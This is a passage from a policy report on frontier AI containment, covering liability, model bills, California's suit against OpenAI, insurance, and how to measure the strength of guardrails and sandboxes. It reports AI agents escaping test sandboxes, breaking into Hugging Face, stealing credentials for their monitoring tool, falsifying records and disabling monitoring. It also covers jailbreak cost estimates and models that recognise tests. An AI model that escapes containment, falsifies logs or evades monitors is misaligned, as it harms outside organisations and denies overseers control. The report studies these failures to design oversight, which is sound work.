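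The largest developers could probably pay for a break-in like July's. An attack that disabled a country's hospitals might cost more than any of them could pay, and a small company running a downloaded model could go bankrupt over much less. Once the possible harm exceeds a developer's assets, a larger possible harm doesn't increase its incentive to take care. The developer with $30 million would take the same care whether its agents could do $100 million of damage or $100 billion.

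The biggest problem for liability is that those who cause harm may not be sued. Shavell points out that victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread across many people. Harm from an agent's attack can be both. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, and some of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so they could not have sued until they found out.

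Fear of lawsuits could lead developers to search their own records less thoroughly for harm. Anthropic discovered its three cases through such a search, and every discovery of that kind creates a possible plaintiff. The law could require developers to search and to tell victims, but that would be a compliance rule.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators inspect careful and careless firms alike. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to inspect. A trial over the July attack could also be expensive, since experts might have to reconstruct the actions of about 700 agents, partly from records that some of them had falsified.

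Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct controls. An escaping agent resembles industrial pollution more than a car crash, because victims may not know it has harmed them or who sent it. Shavell's analysis therefore gives little support to relying on liability alone.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

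In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published two model bills for state legislatures, both of which would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits over harm caused by AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a strict liability bill for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a model caused a catastrophe, its developer would have to pay even if the victims could not prove any defect or carelessness. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

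These totals can accumulate over 12 months, which would help when an agent does a little damage to many people, though someone would still have to trace all the damage to one model. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, and it could not use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. A developer that released the model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions.

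The July attack would probably fall below every threshold, but the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets no minimum loss, so it could apply to smaller incidents. It would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A court would decide whether the model was defective by considering whether a person could have stopped it in time, how well the developer monitored it, and whether the testing was independent and realistic. Having an off switch would not be enough to clear the developer if nobody could use it in practice.

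Because developers hold most of the evidence, the bill would also require them to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years after deploying or releasing a model. If they could not produce a relevant record, the court could assume that it would have counted against them.

That six-year period is a poor fit for an internal research model, because the developer may never release the model. A developer could argue that a model still under test is not a product. The victim could reply that the bill treats every frontier model as a product and counts a company's own use as deployment. Legislators who wanted to cover escapes like July's would do better to mention internal testing explicitly.

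Both bills would leave regulation and state agencies' powers in place, and the product liability bill's list of factors includes many of the safeguards that a containment law would require. The main difference is that a court would decide whether those safeguards were adequate, and only after someone had been harmed.

### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

American courts already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everybody takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category. Developers themselves say that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that no guardrail is perfect, so some risk to other people's systems will remain. Strict liability would also spare juries from working out what reasonable care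 means in a field that changes every few months.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, concedes that courts have traditionally used this category for risks of physical injury and property damage. Stolen data and financial losses fit it less well. A judge might extend the category, particularly if a hacked system controlled something physical, or a state legislature could extend it by statute.

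The escapes of 2026 also don't fit the argument well. The argument depends on danger that remains after reasonable care, but several of the escapes followed basic security mistakes, for which victims might be able to prove negligence. Strict liability would make the most difference if an agent escaped from a sandbox that followed every known good practice.

The choice of liability rule would also affect whether some tests took place. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) study activities that, leaving aside the harm they do, are worth more to society than to the firm carrying them out. Some hacking tests are probably like this, because governments and other companies learn from the results. If a tester had to pay for every accident, however careful it had been, it might run fewer useful tests. Under a negligence rule, a careful tester would not have to pay, but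 the victim would bear the loss.

### How an insurer would set requirements

Developers facing large claims would want insurance, which would give insurers a financial interest in the security of the developers' sandboxes. An insurer could charge less if test credentials expired, require a working alarm, or refuse to cover hacking tests run with an internet connection. These conditions would resemble a standard, but the insurer could revise them at each renewal. An insurer that accepted weak safeguards would lose money on claims, whereas an auditor who approves them may still be rehired.

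To set the price, an insurer would need to know how often escapes happen, how much they cost and how much each safeguard helps. Suppose an escape leads to $200 million in claims, and isolation lowers the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1% (again, invented figures). Isolation would save the insurer an average of $2 million a year, some of which the insurer could pass on as a discount. Even the number of escapes is uncertain now, so any such calculation would be largely guesswork.

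The insurer would also have to estimate how many customers might make claims at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so their yearly total is fairly predictable. But thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and one fault in it could cause damage at many of them in the same week. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. An insurer that ignored this risk could price each policy sensibly and still go bankrupt.

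*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that insurers cannot price AI risk while audits use different methods and developers largely vouch for themselves. It proposes a certificate for each use of an AI system, with scores from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including human control and the completeness of logs. The system would have to reach the minimum on all five, so excellent logs could not make up for having no way to shut it down. Insurers could check that nobody had altered the evidence behind the scores.

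Such a certificate would make fraud harder, but an insurer would still need to know whether systems with a control score of 90 had fewer accidents than systems with a score of 70. That would take years of claims data. Without a reliable way to tell good safeguards from bad ones, the insurer would have to charge careful and careless developers about the same, and insurance could weaken the incentive to take care.

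Some developers would also buy too little insurance. A company with $30 million has little reason to insure itself against a $1 billion claim, because bankruptcy would already protect it from most of the cost. A law that relied on insurers to enforce safety would probably have to make insurance compulsory.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already testing how far existing law reaches. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first state lawsuit specifically over the agents' attacks.

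IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The consumer protection claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct affecting a community or many people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

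Public nuisance is useful here because the state can base its claim on danger to the public as well as on actual damage. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says OpenAI's conduct created a "risk to public safety". A private company suing for compensation would normally have to prove its own loss.

The remedies also go beyond ordinary liability. California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation.

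The court order could have more effect than the penalties. Bonta says companies must not do dangerous things "without proper safeguards in place". A judge who ordered OpenAI to use proper safeguards would have to define them, in effect writing a containment rule for one company.

OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards, and offers to help the attorney general develop industry-wide standards. It also says the state has singled it out, though TheWrap reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well. No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November.

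Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI, including the count of 80 losses of control and an October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. Bonta nevertheless accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency. Whether or not he is right, other developers may decide to publish less about their failures unless the law requires disclosure.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help people the chatbot has harmed, but it would not settle what a developer owes an outside company that the developer's AI agents attack during a test.

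### An industry standard as evidence of care

In a negligence case, the court would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts often look at customs and standards, but that common practice does not settle the matter. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although many tugs lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

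The same reasoning would weaken any defence based on OpenAI's remark that every major lab has this problem. Giving each test run its own credential costs little compared with a break-in at another company. A plaintiff could add that NIST's general security catalogue already called for limited access. A developer that had followed the catalogue could cite that in its defence.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards already have some legal force. One of the paper's authors works at Hugging Face, though the paper came out the year before the attack. The October guidance on AI agents will matter more in future cases, since OpenAI could not have followed it in July. California has not sued for negligence, but the judge could still consider standards when deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unfair or its risks outweighed its value.

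### Damage that nobody can pay for

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues write that the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the actual harm. A cap for AI would make insurance easier to sell, but someone other than the developer would bear the costs of a catastrophe above the cap.

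Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, suggests adding a tax on risky activities when the harm they cause rarely leads to a suit. Liability should still be used as far as possible, with the tax covering only the harm for which nobody would sue. A state could, for example, charge developers for each hacking test run with an internet connection. It would first have to estimate the expected damage from such a test, which is much harder than measuring damage that has already occurred.

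Neither a cap nor a tax helps much if the harm is irreversible. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, compensation would support their families but could not undo the deaths. The threat of paying damages might make the developer more careful beforehand. If it did not, someone would need the power to stop the test before the agent reached the hospital, which a damages claim does not provide.

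### Should compliance protect a developer from suit?

Shavell's model usually favours requiring every firm to meet a minimum standard and also to pay for any harm it causes. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of claims leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If suits are very unlikely or firms can pay very little, liability adds nothing, and the standard has to be as strict as it would be alone.

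Some compliance rules would make liability work better. If AI developers had to keep reliable logs and notify victims promptly, more victims would learn whom to sue. An isolation rule could set the minimum for every dangerous test, while liability would give developers with especially capable agents a financial reason to do more.

The dispute is over whether a developer that meets the standard should be liable if it still causes harm. The original SB 813 offered developers of certified models a defence in court. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill instead provides that following a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability".

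Supporters of a defence can argue that developers will not volunteer for expensive checks if they gain nothing in court. Kierans and colleagues make a related argument for liability caps, which could encourage frontier developers to accept rigorous safety standards and certification. Such protection would also make costs more predictable for a developer whose work benefits other people.

But complete protection from liability would remove the incentive to exceed the minimum standard, and that incentive is the main advantage of combining liability with rules. If legislators had set a low standard because they expected liability to encourage further precautions, the public would be left with only the weak rule.

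A compromise would be to treat compliance as evidence of care that a victim could rebut, such as by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard did not cover. Suppose OpenAI had held a valid safety certificate in July. If the certificate had given it complete protection from liability, Hugging Face would have lost any lawsuit. Under the compromise, Hugging Face could have pointed out that OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and that the company was still running the test in July.

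## Can the strength of a guardrail or a sandbox be measured?

An insurer setting a premium, a judge weighing a safety certificate and an inspector applying a performance standard all need to know how strong a safeguard is. If engineers can measure its strength, lawmakers can set a minimum and regulators can punish developers that fall short. Otherwise lawmakers have to prescribe equipment or a process, wait for better engineering, or leave the matter to the courts.

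In a study introduced by the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), safety researchers McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli compare a model's filter with a handrail. An engineer can test a handrail because people's weight varies within known limits and steel behaves the same from one day to the next. Nobody can yet test a filter in this way. Engineers have no agreed unit for measuring the force of a request, and a filter that has stopped a thousand dangerous requests may let the next one through.

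The York study also offers a tentative five-step ranking of controls. Safety engineers often rank controls when they cannot put a number on each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the usual order of preference, which is to eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. By that logic, disconnecting a hacking test from the internet is better than filtering its traffic. But an inspector cannot use a ranking to decide whether a particular filter is good enough.

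### What a safety integrity level promises

Some industries quantify how reliable their safeguards are. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals, has four safety integrity levels. A level 1 safety function fails once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, and a level 4 function fails once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times.

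In an example from IEC (2022), a valve on a pressure vessel must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. It must also make a rupture 150 times less likely, which puts it in level 2. The required factor depends on how dangerous the plant would be without the safeguard. If an accident would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safeguard with a factor of 80 would reduce that to about once in 800 years.

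Even a valve is hard to test completely. In a worked example from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), the yearly test finds only about 85% of a valve's dangerous faults, because it does not check for internal leaks. Allowing for incomplete tests lowers the whole system's risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

These calculations mainly describe parts that wear out. The IEC calls such failures random and distinguishes them from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, software or maintenance. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which faulty specifications were the main cause of 44%. More than 60% of the failures were already present when the system entered service. Failure statistics for valves would not have revealed those mistakes, so standards of this kind also require particular design measures at each level. *Assurance Cases as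 Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that engineers can often choose between several combinations of measures.

Nearly all failures of AI safeguards are systematic. A filter does not wear out, and if it misses a harmful request, every copy will probably miss the same one. An integrity level for AI would therefore depend mostly on the design measures it requires, and engineers do not yet know which of those work.

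### Counting clean trials

If a safeguard is cheap to test, an inspector can simply try it many times. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 times, an inspector therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the safeguard fails once, the inspector needs roughly 4,700 trials in total.

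The table applies this to the four integrity levels. The hourly rates, which PR electronics lists, are for equipment in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour | Clean trials to show the chance when needed is below the level's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 299 |
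| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 29,956 |

A computer can send 30,000 requests to a filter in an afternoon, but a sandbox has to hold continuously, so its trials are measured in hours. By the same arithmetic, a sandbox that passed 500 hours of trials without an escape could still let an agent out once every 167 hours, or about once a week. Even level 1 would require 300,000 hours without an escape, which would take 34 years with one sandbox or twelve and a half days with a thousand identical ones.

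A low failure rate may also be inadequate at the scale of frontier testing. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping during a test, 20,000 agents would produce about 20 escapes.

### What benchmarks can show

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the calculations. The largest benchmark has 2,100 questions, so a model that answers all of them safely could still give a harmful answer to 1 in 701 questions. Seven of the eight are long enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts.

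According to Kaur, benchmarks give good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, and developers could make this clear by publishing the upper bound along with the score. For the rarest catastrophes, Kaur thinks the field should rely on other evidence instead of asking for longer benchmarks.

Many test questions are also variations on a few templates, so their results are not independent. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 880 independent prompts. Sandbox trials can be even less independent. Once one of OpenAI's agents found a way out, the message board made the others much more likely to follow.

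Benchmarks also leave out much of what a regulator needs to know. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for dangers their designers already knew about. About 79% rely mainly on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Most test a single exchange, but an agent may do damage at the end of a long series of harmless-looking steps.

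A pass rate also has to be combined with how often people make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are more common in real use, so the model would give a hateful answer about seven times as often as a harmful answer on self-harm.

### Attackers look for the weak case

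The 3/n rule assumes that real use resembles the trials. That is reasonable for a valve, because the pressure in a vessel does not change in response to the valve's weaknesses. But if a filter misses only one harmful request in a million, an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly. The failure rate then rises to nearly 100%, although the filter has not changed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on defending Google's model, warns that tests with a fixed list of attacks overlook how a well-resourced attacker adapts to a defence.

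Researchers therefore also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but its experts needed more and more time for some models. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

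*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

A legislator could write such a price into a performance standard, which would at least separate weak filters from stronger ones. But a criminal group or a foreign government could easily afford $14,000. The figure also depends on the testers' skill, and an attacker who has paid it once can share the method for free.

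A skilled attack can still provide much more evidence than a list of prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team of experts defeats 90% of weak filters but only 10% of strong ones. If the team attacks a filter and fails, the odds that the filter is weak fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that it might take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence. However, the whole attack counts as one trial even if the team made a hundred attempts, because each attempt built on the last.

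The calculation works only if someone knows how often the team defeats a weak filter. An inspector could find out by giving the team a filter with a known weakness. For a sandbox, the inspector could secretly leave a harmless opening in a practice copy and see whether the team finds it. If the team misses it, its report that the real sandbox is secure is weak evidence.

### Models that change and recognise tests

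Three thousand trials without a failure are evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that a system that keeps learning in use may become unsafe after it has passed its tests. Most frontier models change in separate releases, which makes the problem easier to manage, but a new model, filter or set of standing instructions can still invalidate the old results. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and settings so that others can at least tell what was tested.

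A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently during one.

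The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The study nevertheless found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model recognised the simulation, considered refusing and then carried out the unsafe instruction. The gap may partly exist because an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

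A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort the evidence that a safeguard works. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme (secretly pursue their own goals). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

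A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, because, as Li and colleagues note, it may think its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A sandbox test could then exaggerate how often agents would attack outsiders in ordinary use. But the misbehaviour could still cause real harm if the simulation is connected to the internet by mistake, as Anthropic's was. For containment, it is safer to assume that the agent will try to get out.

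### Layers that fail together

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a developer can add another. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together only 1% of the time, provided the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten such safeguards. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if they always fail in the same conditions.

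Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. IEC 61508 deals with common-cause failures by assigning a fraction of each safeguard's failures, called beta, to causes that disable both. Suppose a fifth of the failures have a shared cause. Each safeguard then fails 2% of the time for the shared reason and 8% for reasons of its own:

*0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264*

Both safeguards now fail together about 2.6% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for three-quarters of those failures. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers the rate only to about 2.05%. More such safeguards cannot bring it below 2%, so the developer would do better to remove the shared cause.

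A fifth is a high share by industrial standards. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 puts the share at 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for equipment such as sensors and valves. But even a small share matters when the parts are reliable. In the 61508 Association's example, two valves share 10% of their failures, and those shared failures make up about 90% of the chance that neither valve works.

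The petroleum industry can take such fractions from operating experience, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, do. AI safeguards are too new, and change too quickly, to have a comparable record. Developers could estimate the fraction from tests instead. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails, would have them measure and report how strongly the misses of two layers are correlated. For two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is:

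*0.01 + (0.09 × correlation)*

If a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first copy's planned actions, the second is likely to miss many of the same problems because it had the same training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or share a basic design.

Buying the checker from another company may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

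Forecasting a future event is different from spotting a dangerous action, so nobody should put those correlations straight into a safety calculation. But they do show how much correlated misses could weaken a checker. If a model and its checker each failed 10% of the time and their misses had a correlation of 0.8, adding the checker would reduce the failure rate only to 8.2%, the share of cases in which both fail.

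A copy can still be useful, because it checks the action from outside and has no task of its own to finish. But a developer should not multiply the two failure rates together without measuring how often both miss the same action.

A filter and a closed network boundary have less in common, since the filter depends on recognising harmful text and the boundary depends on a list of addresses. But they can still acquire a shared weakness. With the stolen credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, for example, a failure of containment could have disabled the monitoring as well.

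### Which safeguards are easiest to measure

The table compares four safeguards. The results for isolation, detection and shutdown come from individual incidents in 2026, so they are not failure rates.

| Safeguard | What an inspector can measure | Result from 2025 or 2026 | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Share of harmful requests missed; cost of defeating it | No general way past two of four models for under about $14,000 | Attackers with more money or a new method |
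| Isolation | Hours of attack without an escape | OpenAI's agents were back online a day after testing resumed | More capable or more numerous agents |
| Detection | Time from the first forbidden action to the alarm | About three days at the UK institute | Actions that never cause an alarm |
| Shutdown | Time from the alarm until every run has stopped | Under an hour at the UK institute; OpenAI took over five hours to begin | An agent that resists or has copied itself elsewhere |

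A test of a filter has to separate the filter's performance from that of the model behind it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports both how often a harmful instruction gets past the guardrail and how often harm results. The second rate is usually lower because the robot may fail at the harmful task. A standard for filters should use the first rate, because a more capable model will fail less often and make the same filter look worse.

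Isolation is in some ways easier to assess than a filter because an inspector can check it physically. If no cable or wireless link connects a test machine to anything else, the inspector can conclude without 300,000 hours of trials that an agent on it cannot reach the internet directly. The statistical problem becomes serious once the developer adds a connection and relies on software to control it.

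Detection and shutdown are best suited to a performance standard. An inspector can plant a harmless forbidden action at an unannounced time, then record when the alarm sounds and when the last run stops. If staff stopped every run within 30 minutes in 59 consecutive drills, the developer would have shown with 95% confidence that staff miss that limit less than 5% of the time. A developer could complete that many drills in a year. The drills would provide little evidence about how well staff could catch an agent that hides its actions, but they would reveal slow staff and broken alarms, and several of the failures in 2026 were of this kind.

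### Writing a standard without a number

A standard can require honest reporting of uncertainty even when nobody knows how strong a safeguard is. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each safety claim one of three verdicts. A claim is "supported" only if even the cautious bound on the failure rate meets every limit, "refuted" if the observed rate misses a limit or a structural requirement fails, and "unresolved" otherwise. If the limit were one failure in 1,000, a claim based on 500 trials without a failure would be unresolved, because the true rate could be as high as 6 in 1,000.

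That verdict would be useful in law. Fining a developer for an unresolved claim about a safeguard would be unfair if nobody could have resolved it. But a regulator could still refuse to let the developer rely on that safeguard alone, or require the developer to disconnect the test.

*R-BED* also requires a developer to show evidence, such as separate code, data and suppliers, before treating two layers as independent. If a safeguard fails a drill and is the only barrier against a serious harm, the activity has to stop. An inspector can enforce both requirements without knowing how strong any safeguard is.

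Safety cases are the most ambitious way to deal with unknown strength, because their evidence can include design choices and expert judgement as well as tests. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention them in their safety frameworks.

In a safety case for a hacking test, the developer might claim that no agent can affect an outside system. The developer would support this by showing that the machines have no outside connection, the credentials work nowhere else, and an outside team failed to break out. The developer would also have to state the remaining risk, such as the risk that the agents will be more persistent than the team was, and name someone who accepts it.

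Feakins and colleagues support the method but think AI researchers often apply it badly. Many AI safety cases focus on release and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its tests. On this view, a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

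This objection is persuasive for AI because tests are weak evidence about rare failures. Accepting it also makes safety cases more expensive and harder to check, since an inspector would have to judge years of decisions. Feakins and colleagues suggest developing an AI equivalent of integrity levels to give the cases firmer criteria, though they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about such levels.

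Other critics doubt the value of safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing a case for a conclusion harms people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which a company produces an impressive document to justify what it had already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case comes from the search for hazards. But regulators will also receive bad cases, and a developer with a release date has a strong reason to write a bad one.

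A law could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to state in advance what evidence would disprove its safety case. For OpenAI's test, the central claim would have been that the agents could not reach the internet, and what staff saw in May would have disproved it. If the law had also required the company to stop the test as soon as evidence contradicted the safety case, it would have ended more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

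## Which safety practices of other industries carry over to AI

Regulators in several older industries can stop dangerous work when the evidence for its safety no longer holds, and can fine a company before anyone gets hurt. Each of their rules works for reasons that may not apply if lawmakers copy it into AI law. A rule may depend, for instance, on a hazard that behaves the same way for decades, or on inspectors who know the equipment about as well as its owner does.

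### Chemical plants: a separate way to shut down

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures within range. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, covers a second system whose only job is to make the plant safe when something goes wrong. This second system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that one fault cannot disable both.

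Engineers then count the barriers between a fault and an accident. A barrier counts only if it works whatever caused the fault and whether or not the other barriers have failed. Suppose a cooling pump breaks down once in 10 years. The operator misses the alarm one time in 10, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100 (all invented figures). The yearly chance that the vessel bursts is:

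*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001*

That is once in a million years. However, the engineer cannot count the alarm and the shutdown system as two barriers if they read the same pressure sensor.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards and follow accepted engineering practice. They must also investigate any incident that could have caused a catastrophic release. The plants audit themselves at least every three years, and OSHA inspects some of them. Its fines are small, at most about $16,550 for a serious violation and ten times that for a wilful one.

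A shutdown system separate from the controller carries over well to AI because it works even if nobody understands why the controller failed. In an AI test, the equivalent would be a stop command that doesn't depend on any machine or credential the agents can reach. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them, so a chemical engineer would not have counted that tool as an independent barrier.

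Unlike rising pressure, an intelligent adversary may deliberately target the shutdown system. In 2017 attackers planted malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant's engineers found it only after the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Separation that is adequate for accidents may therefore be too weak for an agent that is trying to get past it.

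### Aviation software: more rigour where failure is worse

Aircraft makers put more effort into software whose failure could do more damage. DO-178C, the industry's guideline for flight software, assigns each piece of software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would affect nothing. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must confirm more of the results.

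Developers of aircraft software have to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. The American and European aviation authorities can audit these records. They can refuse to certify an aircraft, which keeps it from carrying passengers, and can ground one already in service.

Grading by severity works only if someone judges the severity correctly. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of one flight-control function on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic and let the function depend on a single sensor. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

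*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes copying the five levels for AI security. A system would be at level D if its failure would only inconvenience users, at level C if it would cause people financial or emotional harm, and at level B if that harm would be significant. Level A would cover systems whose failure would cause any physical harm, or disruption on the scale of a financial collapse. The developer would file a certification plan and records showing that it had met the requirements for the system's level.

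Regulators would assign the level based on the consequences of a complete system failure, without estimating its likelihood. This is sensible because reliable failure rates are scarce. Regulators could also change the requirements as new attacks appeared, without changing the levels.

However, Cox does not say what each level would require anyone to do. The levels also suit a system with one use, such as a bank's identity check, better than a general-purpose model. The same frontier model might write birthday cards and help to run a hospital. Almost every such model would be rated level A if judged by its worst plausible failure, so the ratings would not help an inspector much.

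Cost is another obstacle. Cox cites estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, and warns that hastily imposed requirements would encourage companies to game them. Kierans and colleagues argue, however, that aviation's rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Both may be right about aircraft, which earn money for decades, but a frontier model has only months to recover the cost of certification.

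DO-178C, the aviation software standard, fits the model badly because nobody can trace a refusal to a line of code when the behaviour comes from training. But the network gateway, the stop command and the service that issues credentials are ordinary software. They are far smaller than the model and don't have to change whenever it does. A regulator could reasonably ask for aviation-style records and tests of those parts.

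### Nuclear power: permission before operation

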